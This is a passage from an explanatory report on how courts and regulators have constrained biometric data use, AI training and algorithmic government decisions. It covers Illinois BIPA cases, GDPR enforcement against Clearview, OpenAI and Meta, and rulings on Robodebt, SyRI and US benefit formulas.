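Courts were unlikely to award such sums in full. The first BIPA case to reach a jury, in 2022, produced a $228 million verdict against the railway company BNSF, or $5,000 for each of 45,600 drivers. The judge later set the award aside because BIPA's damages are discretionary, and BNSF settled for $75 million. But the threat of such awards helped plaintiffs in negotiations. *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive*, by the corporate defense firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, complains that plaintiffs' lawyers used the threat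 of ruinous damages to inflate their demands.

The judges in *Cothron* shared some of this unease and suggested that the legislature revisit the question. In August 2024, the legislature amended the law so that repeated scans of the same person by the same method count as one violation and allow at most one recovery. The same applies to repeated disclosures to the same recipient. Legislators also confirmed that people can sign the release electronically.

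The amendment didn't specify whether it applied to cases already in court. In *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*, decided on 1 April 2026, the Seventh Circuit applied it to all pending cases. Under the old rule, one truck driver with about 1,500 fingerprint scans stood to gain as much as $7.5 million. Illinois law generally applies a new rule to pending cases if it changes only the remedy, not what people may do. The plaintiffs argued that the amendment did affect conduct, because it removed the financial incentive to stop violating BIPA. The court accepted that rational companies weigh the cost of complying against their likely liability, but observed that every change in remedies affects that calculation.

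*Clay* binds only federal courts, and Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* notes that the Illinois appellate courts had not yet ruled on retroactivity. Duffy, Ortiz and Moore (2026) warn employers in *Steps For Employers After 7th Circ. BIPA Retroactivity Ruling* that, under the amendment, a worker might still recover separately for different scanning methods or different recipients of the data. The amendment also doesn't expressly limit damages for having no data destruction policy. Still, lawyers expect settlements to shrink, according to Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026).

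The amendment probably hasn't removed a large employer's reason to comply. A 30% chance of losing $1 million is an expected cost of $300,000, and a consent form costs far less. But an employer with 20 workers now risks only $20,000 plus the plaintiff's legal fees, and may never be sued if no lawyer wants the case.

### Time clocks and lawyers' fees

Business groups had wanted relief from BIPA long before *Cothron*. Beecher Local's *IL biometrics privacy reforms apply to past cases, too* (2026) describes a stream of easy settlements, often worth millions of dollars. A worker might get a few hundred dollars and the lawyers a few million. Many of the suits accused employers of using fingerprint time clocks without the right forms and didn't involve face recognition or AI. The workers usually didn't claim that their data had been stolen or misused.

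BIPA's defenders can reply that compliance is cheap. In *Rosenbach*, the Illinois Supreme Court said that a business's compliance costs are likely to be trivial compared with the harm from lost biometric data. It is hard to have much sympathy for an employer that ignores a ten-year-old law requiring a one-page form. Workers also have less choice than Facebook users, since refusing the scan may mean losing the job. And since no agency enforces BIPA, the law would have little effect if lawyers couldn't make money from it.

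Per-scan damages were hard to defend, because they depended on how often people clocked in and had little to do with how much harm a company might cause. But that is not a good argument against letting workers sue, and the legislature didn't accept it. An earlier bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *HB5374*, would have reduced the damages and exempted employers whose union contracts set their own biometric rules. It failed, and the 2024 amendment left companies' duties and the right to sue intact.

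*Cothron* is also a warning for strategic litigants. The plaintiff won on the law, but the victory was so large that it gave the defendants a strong case to take to the legislature. Within 18 months, plaintiffs were worse off than if the court had adopted a per-person rule and the statute had stayed unchanged. They had lost the bargaining power that uncertainty had given them.

### What companies did in response

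The clearest evidence of a wider effect is that some companies withhold products or features in Illinois. In 2018 Google released an app feature that matched users' selfies with faces in famous paintings, but blocked it in Illinois and Texas. Sony doesn't sell its robot dog Aibo, which learns to recognise its owners' faces, in Illinois. Google's Nest cameras can identify who is at the door in most of the United States, but not in Illinois. Amazon's Ring added a similar feature to its doorbells in December 2025 and also left out Illinois.

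Publicity and changing tastes can't easily explain this pattern, because they don't stop at a state border. It is less clear that the pattern is a success. BIPA doesn't ban any of these features. Getting consent is hard for a doorbell camera, which films visitors who have signed nothing, and withholding the feature protects them. But Google could have asked people for consent before matching their selfies with paintings. It apparently decided that a novelty wasn't worth the legal risk, so users in Illinois got no feature instead of one with better privacy.

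Lawsuits may also be influencing where companies store biometric data. In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit by owners of Samsung phones and tablets because the owners had not plausibly alleged that Samsung had their data, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*. *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in September, in a similar case about Apple's Photos app, a judge ruled that faceprints in Apple's cloud count as Apple's even when encrypted. The judge did decertify one of the three classes. Holland (2026), in *Apple can't escape trial in massive class action over photo face scans*, expects either a trial or a settlement. If both rulings stand, a company has a good reason to keep face templates on the user's device, where a data breach at the company can't expose them.

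There is much less evidence about employers, although they have faced many of the suits. Duffy and colleagues advise them to get signed releases before the first scan, check that old data is deleted, and write BIPA duties and indemnities into contracts with the firms that supply time clocks. They also suggest giving up scanners that aren't worth the trouble. Suppliers have reason to cooperate, since plaintiffs have sued them too. Kronos, which makes time clocks, paid $15.3 million to settle one such case. But legal advice is only evidence of what careful employers are told. Nobody seems to have measured how many Illinois employers now obtain consent, or compared them with employers in neighboring Indiana.

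The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of compliance. Hundreds were pending when the court decided *Rosenbach*, and Vedder's *BIPA Bellwether* (2026) puts the total over the past decade in the thousands. The continued suits suggest that liability didn't make every company comply, but plaintiffs can sue over scans from up to five years ago, so many of the later cases may concern employers that have since changed their practices. Consent forms don't always end a case either. Law360's *Universal Trucker Gets Class OK In Ill. Biometric Privacy Row* reports that in June 2026 a judge certified a class of workers against a trucking company even though some of them might have signed forms.

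### Voices and chatbots

Plaintiffs are now using BIPA against AI products that its drafters did not anticipate. The statute has covered voiceprints since 2008, but they matter more now that so many products process speech. BIPA doesn't define "voiceprint". Courts generally distinguish a plain recording from a set of measurements that could identify the speaker, so the outcome depends on what the software does with the sound. In an early case, a customer sued McDonald's over an automated system that took drive-through orders, and in 2022 a federal judge let the voiceprint claim proceed. In December 2025 an Illinois woman sued Fireflies.AI, whose software joins online meetings and transcribes them. She had never signed up for it, but alleged that it made a voiceprint of her when someone else used it in a meeting she attended.

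Meta faces a similar claim from another Illinois woman. In a ruling made public in June 2026, a judge refused to end the case because the two sides still disputed whether Meta had obtained her voice recordings in a form that could identify her, according to Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*. The answer depends on technical evidence and internal documents as much as on legal argument, so discovery could matter a great deal. A company that only needs to transcribe speech can avoid much of the risk by not computing anything that distinguishes one speaker from another, but a meeting assistant that labels who said what can't easily avoid doing so.

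Law360's *SpaceXAI's Grok Sued For Breaking Ill. Law With Face Scans* describes a new kind of face-scan case, a proposed class action accusing the maker of the chatbot Grok of illegally collecting biometric data from people who upload photos of themselves for editing. An image model has to process a face to edit it, but it doesn't necessarily have to identify the person. BIPA defines a biometric identifier to include any "scan of hand or face geometry", and the plaintiffs will presumably argue that this covers the processing even if Grok never identifies anyone. If they win, the written-release rule could apply to many ordinary photo-editing tools, and their makers would have to either ask for consent or stop offering the tools in Illinois.

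## How have European data protection cases limited the data AI may use?

Unlike BIPA, the GDPR covers almost any information about an identifiable person and is enforced mostly by public authorities, often after a complaint from a campaign group such as noyb. The authorities have affected AI most by making companies stop using data, or threatening to. Their fines have achieved much less, since Clearview has ignored most of its own and OpenAI persuaded a court to annul its Italian one.

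### The rules on personal data

Under the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, an organisation needs one of six legal grounds to collect, store or analyse personal data. The two that matter most for AI are consent, which people must give freely and be able to withdraw, and "legitimate interest". A company that relies on legitimate interest must have a lawful aim, must need the data to achieve it, and must show that the interests and rights of the people concerned don't outweigh its own. AI developers usually rely on legitimate interest because a company that trains a model on billions of web pages can't realistically ask everyone who appears in them for consent.

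European data protection law gives extra protection to biometric data used to identify people and to information about health, religion, politics or sexuality. A company that relies on legitimate interest to use such data also needs explicit consent or another specific exception, such as when the person has clearly chosen to make the data public.

People can object when a company relies on legitimate interest to process their data, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. They can also ask it to erase data it holds unlawfully or no longer needs. Both rights are hard to apply to AI, because deleting a post from a training set doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

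For the most serious breaches of the GDPR, an authority can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An order to stop using the data may cost the company even more. Companies outside the EU must also obey the GDPR if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Britain kept almost identical rules when it left the EU.

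### Clearview AI and the unpaid fines

Clearview had no office in the EU, so each country's data protection authority could act on its own. France, Greece and Italy each fined the company €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands added €30.5 million in 2024. A British fine of £7.5 million and a further French penalty for disobeying the first decision bring the total to roughly €100 million, the figure given in Biometric Update's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint from Austrian NGO over EU data collection*. The authorities also ordered Clearview to delete their residents' data.

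Clearview appealed against the British fine. In the other countries, it neither paid the fines nor stopped processing Europeans' data, according to CyberInsider. It has no obvious assets in Europe for an authority to seize, and American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign fines.

The parties to the British case have spent years arguing over jurisdiction. In October 2023 a tribunal agreed that Clearview's activities had enough connection with Britain but held that they were outside the scope of data protection law, as 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment* explains. Clearview's customers were by then foreign police forces and government agencies, and the tribunal thought the law did not apply to services for foreign states. A higher tribunal reversed the decision in October 2025. It found that Clearview's work was related to monitoring people in Britain and that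 selling to foreign governments didn't exempt it, according to *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), a statement by the ICO, the British data protection regulator.

Clearview then went to the Court of Appeal, which heard the case on 19–21 October 2026. The campaign group Privacy International intervened against the company (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). Clearview denies that it monitors anyone's behaviour and argues that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). Presumably it can't easily tell which of the billions of faces in its database belong to British residents. Even if the regulator wins, the first tribunal must still decide whether Clearview broke the law and deserved the fine, which is now more than four years old.

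Because fines against Clearview AI had failed, noyb filed a criminal complaint with Austrian prosecutors in October 2025. Some data protection breaches are crimes in Austria, and executives could go to jail, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail* reports that the Dutch authority has also been looking into fining Clearview's managers personally. If prosecutors take the Austrian case, executives who want to travel to Europe can't ignore it as easily as an American company can ignore a Greek fine.

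The fines don't seem to have limited what Clearview collects. Its database held about 20 billion images when Britain fined it in 2022, has roughly tripled since, and still includes European faces. European law has probably helped to keep European police from using Clearview, because a police force, unlike Clearview, can't ignore its own country's regulator. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police because officers had used Clearview unlawfully, and Clearview has since said that it has no customers in the EU.

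### Italy's case against OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had much more leverage over OpenAI, which wanted to keep its Italian users. On 20 March 2023 a bug let some people see the titles of other users' ChatGPT conversations. Ten days later the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. In April the Garante listed what OpenAI had to do before the ban could end.

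OpenAI published a fuller privacy notice, let people object to the use of their data for training and started asking Italian users to confirm their age. The service returned after about four weeks. That same week, OpenAI also gave users worldwide a setting to keep their conversations out of training. The changes in Italy closely matched the Garante's conditions and came within weeks of them, so they were mostly due to the ban. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) argues that none of the changes, including the worldwide setting, would have happened voluntarily. That is probably too strong, since OpenAI had already stopped training on its business customers' data by default before the ban.

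The investigation continued, and in late 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data "without having an adequate legal basis" and hadn't told people enough about it, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The regulator also accused OpenAI of failing to report the March 2023 breach, launching without age checks and not carrying out a publicity campaign ordered in 2023. It ordered OpenAI to run a six-month campaign on radio, on television, in newspapers and online to tell Italians about ChatGPT's use of data.

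A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount, and annulled the whole decision a year later. It ruled only that the Garante no longer had the power to decide, and didn't consider whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

OpenAI had no European base when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority could investigate. On 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante formally began proceedings, the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its European base and became the lead regulator. The Garante sent Ireland the part of the case about continuing breaches and kept the part about breaches it considered finished. The court rejected this division, relying on a 2019 opinion by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. It held that a pending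 case must move to the new lead authority unless the original authority has already made its final decision. The judge reasoned that a court would otherwise have to examine the alleged breaches to decide which authority could investigate them. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* adds that other national authorities had transferred their OpenAI files to Ireland, which the court took as support for its reading.

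The legal analysis *Establish, Then Escape?* objects that the court never showed how Ireland could punish conduct that had ended before OpenAI had any base there. If Ireland can't punish it, no authority can. About a dozen authorities are investigating the Chinese company DeepSeek, which has no EU base. On the Rome court's reasoning, DeepSeek could stop all of those cases by opening an EU office and having it recognised a month before the first fine. This seems a serious problem, though it depends on a narrow view of Ireland's powers that the Court of Justice hasn't confirmed. The Garante said in March that it would need to read the court's reasons before deciding whether to appeal, and there seem to be no reports of an appeal.

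Other large GDPR fines have also gone unpaid or been annulled. According to PPC Land, noyb said in 2025 that big technology firms had paid only 0.6% of the Irish authority's fines against them, many of which were under appeal. In March 2026 a court in Luxembourg annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon, although it largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law. Authorities still impose such fines. In November 2026 the Garante fined Meta €805 million over a Facebook feature that scanned the photos on users' phones, as EconoTimes' *Italy Orders Facebook Gallery Changes, Fines Meta €805 Million* reports.

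### The pause in Meta's training

In May 2024 Meta told its European users that it would start training AI the following month on their public posts, photos and comments. It relied on legitimate interest, so users had to fill in a form to opt out. noyb complained to the authorities in eleven countries and asked them to act urgently. In June, after talks with the Irish authority, Meta agreed to pause the plan across the EU.

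The Irish authority went further against X, which was using Europeans' public posts to train the chatbot Grok. In August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order to stop this. X agreed to stop the disputed processing permanently, and the case ended in September without a ruling. The Cross-Border Data Forum says no lead authority had used its power to seek such an order in an AI case before.

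Both episodes left open whether a company may train a model on people's posts without asking them. During Meta's pause, the Irish authority put that question to the European Data Protection Board.

### The Board's opinion on AI models

The Board answered in Opinion 28/2024, which it adopted in December 2024. It dealt with three issues.

- **Does a trained model contain personal data?** Sometimes. A developer can call a model anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that anyone could extract personal data from it or obtain such data through ordinary queries. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to it.
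- **Can legitimate interest justify training?** Yes, if the company passes the usual test of aim, necessity and balance. It matters whether people could reasonably expect this use of their data, where the data came from and what the company does to protect them. Filtering out sensitive data or offering an easy way to object can tip the balance in the company's favour.
- **What if the training was unlawful?** An authority can fine the developer or order it to delete some of the data, or even the whole model. A business that uses someone else's model should check how the developer trained it. But if the developer makes the model truly anonymous, the earlier breach shouldn't affect its later use.

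The opinion didn't give a clear yes or no. It guides the authorities but doesn't bind courts, and it leaves most of the balancing to individual cases. In practice it helped developers, who could now aim for a set of safeguards instead of worrying that they needed consent. Developers may fear an order to delete a model much more than a fine, but an authority would have to show that a milder order wouldn't be enough.

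### Meta's restart and the Cologne ruling

Meta announced in April 2025 that it would begin training its AI the following month. It had rewritten its notices, made it easier to object, and added steps to remove identifying details and filter the model's answers. But it still used adults' public posts unless they objected, so the Cross-Border Data Forum overstates the change when it says that the new conditions "bore little resemblance to its original proposal".

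A German consumer association asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop Meta's AI training before it started. The court refused on 23 May 2025. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and thought that no equally effective alternative would use less personal data. In weighing users' interests, it considered that the posts were already public, that Meta removed details such as full names and email addresses, and that people could object or make their posts private. It also decided that the stricter rules on sensitive data didn't prohibit the training. Hamburg's data protection authority, which had been considering its own emergency order, then decided against it.

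noyb thinks the Cologne court got this wrong. In 2023 the Court of Justice had ruled that Meta couldn't rely on legitimate interest to personalise adverts without consent, and noyb argues that the same should be true of a more intrusive use. It also points out that a person without a Facebook account may appear in a friend's post and never hear about the training. Meta's reply is that it uses only public material and that its AI needs European data to understand European languages and culture. The argument about people without accounts seems to me the harder one for Meta to answer, because a right to object is of little use to someone who doesn't know there is anything to object to.

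The Cologne case was an urgent application, so the judges made only a summary review of the facts, and their ruling didn't settle the law for the rest of Europe. But it made later attempts to stop the training harder, because training had begun. In August 2025 an appeal court in Schleswig rejected a similar request from SOMI, a Dutch foundation, because it had waited too long to claim urgency. Anyone who wants to stop a company from training a model has to sue quickly, since ordering a model's deletion is a much bigger step for a judge than delaying its training.

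### Why mass damages claims are harder than in Illinois

The GDPR gives people a right to compensation, including for distress, but sets no fixed sum. Meta might have asked European users for consent if they could collect $1,000 each, as Illinois residents can under BIPA.

In the leading case, *Österreichische Post* (C-300/21), Austria's postal service had used an algorithm to guess people's political sympathies from facts such as where they lived. One man was offended to learn that it had linked him to a particular party, and sued for €1,000. In May 2023, the Court of Justice held that anyone seeking damages for a GDPR breach must prove that the breach caused them harm, which is close to the opposite of the *Rosenbach* rule in Illinois. The harm doesn't have to be serious, but damages should only compensate for it, not punish the company.

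Small awards can still add up to a large sum when many people receive them. In November 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that losing control of one's data can by itself count as harm, and suggested about €100 for people whose details strangers had scraped from Facebook. If a European court awarded that much to 6.9 million people, the number eligible for Facebook's Illinois settlement, the company would owe €690 million. Getting that many people into one case is the bigger difficulty. If people had to sign up and only 2% did, the total would fall to €13.8 million.

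In Britain, Richard Lloyd tried to avoid this difficulty by suing Google on behalf of more than four million iPhone users whom it had allegedly tracked without consent. He proposed damages of £750 each, or about £3 billion in total. The UK Supreme Court stopped the claim in 2021 because the law required proof of harm to each person, and Lloyd hadn't tried to provide it. *Lloyd v Google* concerned an older data protection act, but it has discouraged mass claims since. In 2024 the Court of Appeal also rejected a claim on behalf of about 1.6 million hospital patients whose records had gone to Google's AI company DeepMind. The patients' circumstances differed too much for one person to represent them all.

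British claimants may get some help from a case about 432 police officers whose pension statements went to old addresses. In October, the UK Supreme Court was still considering whether data protection claims must reach a minimum level of seriousness (*Michael Farley and 431 others (Respondents) v Paymaster (1836) Limited*, 2026). Lawyers think the case could make mass claims possible again, according to Law360's *Justices To Test Damages Threshold In Data Privacy Claims*. But even if the officers win, *Lloyd* will still make it hard to sue on behalf of millions of people without evidence from each of them.

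The EU has tried to make group cases easier. Since June 2023 its Representative Actions Directive has required member states to let approved organisations sue on behalf of consumers for injunctions and compensation, including over breaches of the GDPR. However, it forbids punitive damages and lets each country decide whether people must opt in. Germany requires them to, while Dutch cases can include all residents who don't opt out. The losing side normally pays the winner's costs, and some countries restrict outside funding, so a nonprofit takes a much larger risk than an American firm working for a share of the damages.

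noyb became an approved organisation in late 2024. When it threatened Meta with a case over AI training in May 2025, it calculated that €500 for each of about 400 million European users would come to €200 billion. The number makes a good headline, but noyb would need to persuade judges that all those people had suffered harm worth €500, and find a way to include them in the case.

### The proposal to write AI training into the GDPR

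Legislators may settle the main question before the courts do. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to say expressly that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI. It also proposed an unconditional right to object and a limited exception for sensitive data that remains in a training set despite efforts to remove it.

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its own version on 21 October 2026. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that this version keeps the main idea, so companies would not need consent. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that it does not adopt the Commission's narrower definition of personal data. That definition could have taken some AI training data outside the GDPR altogether.

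Schrems warns that everything people have ever typed into a digital system will become "fair game for AI corporations", according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026). Other campaigners call the plan a blanket permission. Supporters can answer that many developers already rely on legitimate interest, and that the amendment would end a dispute that takes up everyone's time. How much the amendment would change depends on the balancing test. Future cases will be about safeguards if companies must still show that theirs are good enough. But if judges read the new words as deciding the balance in advance, noyb will lose its best argument against Meta.

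None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council and the Commission. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Parliament's political groups were still far apart in early October.

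## What have courts required of governments that decide by algorithm?

When governments decide by algorithm, courts have required a legal basis for each decision, reasons that the person affected can contest, and some check that the software works. They have rarely told governments to stop using algorithms altogether. Governments that lost have usually dropped the challenged system, but several later introduced a similar one.

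### Three legal grounds

In the United States, most of these cases rely on due process. The Constitution bars a state from taking away someone's liberty or property without a fair procedure, and "property" includes some public jobs as well as benefits the person is legally entitled to. A fair procedure usually means notice of the decision, the reasons for it and a chance to contest it. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), judges weigh what the person could lose, how far an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of error, and what the safeguard would cost the government. The cost of having staff review each case therefore counts in the government's favour, but counts for less if the software is often wrong.

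Under administrative law, an agency has only the powers that legislation gives it. If a statute requires a benefit to be calculated one way, the agency can't use a formula that calculates it another way. Many agencies must also consult the public before they adopt a new rule, and a court can strike down a formula if the agency skipped that step.

European claimants often use human rights law instead. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, and a state may interfere with it only if a clear law allows the interference and it is proportionate to a legitimate aim. People can challenge a system under Article 8 even if it has never made a mistake about them.

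### How Robodebt created false debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme broke the second kind of rule. Australian law bases many benefits on what a person earns in each fortnight, which recipients report every two weeks. From July 2015 to November 2019, the government compared those reports with tax records, which showed only the total an employer had paid over a longer period. The software divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period, which was often whatever the employer had given, according to a royal commission report quoted by barnoldlaw (2023).

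Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight. A recipient can earn $100 a fortnight without losing any of the benefit, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. A café employs a casual worker all year but gives her shifts in only 13 of the 26 fortnights. She earns $2,000 in each of those and claims the benefit only in the other 13, correctly reporting no earnings.

1. The tax record shows $26,000 for the year, so the software assumes that she earned $1,000 every fortnight.
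2. On that income, her benefit would fall by half of $900, or $450, which leaves $50.
3. She received $500, so the software finds an overpayment of $450 for each fortnight on the benefit.
4. Over 13 fortnights, she appears to owe $5,850. A 10% penalty, which the government added to some debts, brings this to $6,435.

She actually owes nothing. Averaging is reliable only for people who earn about the same every fortnight, and many benefit recipients don't. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the method for the royal commission, points out on Austaxpolicy that it works especially badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

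Recipients got a letter and a chance to correct the figures. But if they didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips that were sometimes several years old, the software treated the average as their real income, so they had to disprove debts that the government had no evidence they owed.

### The test case and two settlements

The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) records that a tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 cases by May 2017. Each decision applied to only one person's debt. The government kept the system running and didn't appeal to a court that could have settled the question for everyone.

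Victoria Legal Aid then brought a test case for Deanna Amato, a government worker who supposedly owed $2,754. After she sued, officials recalculated the debt as $1.48 and cleared it, according to The New Daily's *Centrelink clears robo-debt in legal case* (2019). She continued the case, and in November 2019 the government conceded that the averaging, the penalty and the seizure of her tax refund had been unlawful. It also agreed to pay her $92 in interest, Victoria Legal Aid reports.

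Eight days before that concession, the law firm Gordon Legal had filed a class action. The government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million of it. It announced in May 2020 that it would refund the $751 million, and it had paid most of the refunds before it settled the class action six months later, although Fraser and Stardust describe the repayment as part of the settlement. The settlement added $112 million, mainly to make up for lost interest. The lawsuits still probably caused the refunds, since years of tribunal decisions and critical reports had not led to them.

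The judge who approved the settlement in 2021 saw little evidence that ministers or officials had known they were breaking the law. A royal commission set up the next year published thousands of documents, including many that had not come out through discovery in the class action. They showed that in 2014 lawyers inside the social services department had raised doubts about averaging. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few months later didn't mention averaging and said that no new legislation was necessary.

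With these documents, class members could allege misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or didn't care whether they were, and that they were at least reckless about the harm. The government agreed to a second settlement, worth up to $548.5 million, which a judge approved in June 2026. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), people who repaid unlawful debts can take $1,750 without further proof or ask for an individual assessment. The last people assessed may not be paid until July 2028.

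The government expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years. Instead, it has returned the money it collected, agreed to pay up to $660 million more, and covered its own legal and administrative costs.

Officials did change the rule. An internal instruction released through Right to Know forbids staff to base debts solely on averaged tax data. But the agency had also been using a related method called income apportionment, which spread the pay for one work period across two or more benefit fortnights. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Miscalculation*, it sometimes used this method unlawfully until the law changed in December 2020. *Lessons in lawfulness* (Anderson, 2023) reports that the agency told the Commonwealth Ombudsman about the problem only in February 2023. Services Australia maintains in *Information about income apportionment*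 that this "is not Robodebt", and the method did start from people's actual pay. Still, a government that had just lost a case over spreading income across fortnights might have been expected to check whether it was doing so in other ways. In late 2025 Parliament retrospectively validated the old apportionment calculations.

### The Dutch fraud-detection system SyRI

Dutch campaigners defeated SyRI ("system risk indication") in court without having to show that it had wrongly accused anyone. The system combined government records such as those on work, tax, housing and benefits. Its risk model gave points for suspicious combinations, and more points for less probable ones. Staff checked cases above a cut-off score and could then issue a "risk report", which marked someone as worth investigating. Authorities could keep the report for two years without telling the person.

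A coalition that included Dutch human rights lawyers and the group Privacy First sued the state, and the country's largest trade union federation joined them. The government responded by citing its losses to fraud, which it put at €153 million for social security and between €500 million and €1 billion for welfare. The claimants didn't dispute these figures. The government also said that SyRI was a simple decision tree, not a self-learning system, but refused to disclose the model because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection.

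In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), The Hague District Court accepted that fighting fraud was important enough to justify some intrusion, and it didn't object to risk profiles as such. But because the model was secret, the court couldn't check how it worked or whether it linked fraud to poverty or an immigrant background. That was a serious concern because the government had used SyRI only in "problem" neighbourhoods. The law also didn't require an independent body to review each project in advance. The court therefore held that the rules on SyRI breached Article 8, but it left in force a separate provision that lets agencies share data to fight fraud.

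The government didn't appeal. Privacy First, one of the claimants, says that pressure from the lawsuit had already led Rotterdam and other cities to stop using SyRI in 2019. It has an interest in saying this, but Rotterdam's mayor did end one project that summer because it "went too far", according to DutchNews.nl (2019). It was unclear whether SyRI had found any fraud in the four other areas where authorities had tried it, so they may have lost little by stopping.

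Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction* found that officials kept profiling dozens of poor neighbourhoods in much the same way after SyRI ended, through the same group of agencies. Their risk indicators included being a single mother who had a baby while on welfare. In some of these projects, the benefits authorities used an algorithm from the childcare benefits scandal, in which the state falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud. The government eventually promised to halt all neighbourhood projects against benefits fraud, and Lighthouse Reports' *Digital profiling of Dutch low income, minority neighbourhoods spirals* (2024) links the decision to its journalists' work. Those journalists could hold the government to the standard set by the SyRI ruling, although the ruling hadn't made the agencies comply.

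The Dutch parliament has also given some data-sharing a firmer legal basis. A law in force since March 2025 regulates four existing partnerships against organised crime and money laundering, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024). Campaigners called the bill "Super SyRI", though it sets conditions and safeguards. In May 2026 a state commission on discrimination recommended a temporary stop to data-driven profiling in fraud and crime enforcement, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026). The commission complained that people often still don't know they are being profiled or by what criteria.

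### Home care, unemployment benefits and teachers' jobs

American courts have been most willing to intervene when people were losing something they depended on and couldn't find out why. In 2016 Arkansas began using a formula, rather than nurses' judgment, to decide how much home care disabled people needed. The state argued that nurses' judgments were inconsistent and that a formula would treat similar people alike. Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32.

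Legal Aid of Arkansas sued for Bradley Ledgerwood and six others, and the case revealed errors in the software, including in how it accounted for cerebral palsy. The state's supreme court upheld a temporary order for the plaintiffs in 2017. The next year a trial judge struck down the rule because the state hadn't properly told the public that it was switching to a formula. Because the ruling was about how Arkansas had adopted the formula, the state could try again, and in 2019 it introduced a different assessment system.

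The plaintiffs in *K.W. v. Armstrong* won a broader ruling in Idaho. The state had cut the care budgets of adults with developmental disabilities, and when they asked how it had calculated the new amounts, it called the formula a trade secret. The ACLU of Idaho got a court order requiring the state to disclose it. The formula's designers had thrown out about two-thirds of their historical records because the data were incomplete or didn't make sense. In 2016 a federal judge held that the state had violated due process by setting budgets arbitrarily and by sending notices that gave people too little information to contest them. Idaho settled and agreed to develop a new method.

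Michigan used software to accuse people of unemployment fraud in an attempt to save labour. Its MiDAS system, launched in 2013, sent questionnaires to claimants, often through online accounts they no longer used, and could treat a failure to reply as fraud. Claimants alleged that it also spread a quarter's earnings evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt did. The penalty could be four times the alleged overpayment.

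The United Auto Workers and several claimants sued in April 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings later that year. Its own review later found that 85% of about 40,000 such findings were wrong. The error rate was 44% among some 22,600 cases in which staff had played a part. Human review helped but fell far short of making the accusations reliable. The state had to recheck more than 60,000 cases and refund about $21 million, which also weakens the argument that individual review costs too much.

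Houston's school district used software owned by SAS, a private company, to estimate each teacher's effect on pupils' test results, and teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. SAS kept its code secret, so teachers couldn't check their scores. In May 2017 a federal judge rejected the teachers' claim that the scores were too inaccurate to use, because the constitutional test for that claim required only a rational link to a legitimate aim. But he let them go to trial on the claim that the secrecy denied them a fair procedure. He didn't think SAS had to reveal its code, because the district could stop using the scores to dismiss people.

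The district settled that October and promised not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify. The lawsuit was only partly responsible for the change, because the school board had already failed to renew the SAS contract in 2016.

### Live face recognition in Wales

Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, sued South Wales Police after its cameras had probably scanned his face twice, once while he was shopping and once at a protest. The system compared passers-by with a watchlist, alerted an officer to any match and deleted everyone else's data almost immediately. Bridges, supported by the campaign group Liberty, lost in the High Court but won on appeal in August 2020.

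The Court of Appeal found three faults. The police's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the list and where to place the cameras. The force had also assessed the privacy risks inadequately and had never properly checked whether the software was less accurate for women or ethnic minorities. However, the judges thought the scans of Bridges himself were proportionate, so police could resume scanning once they had fixed these faults.

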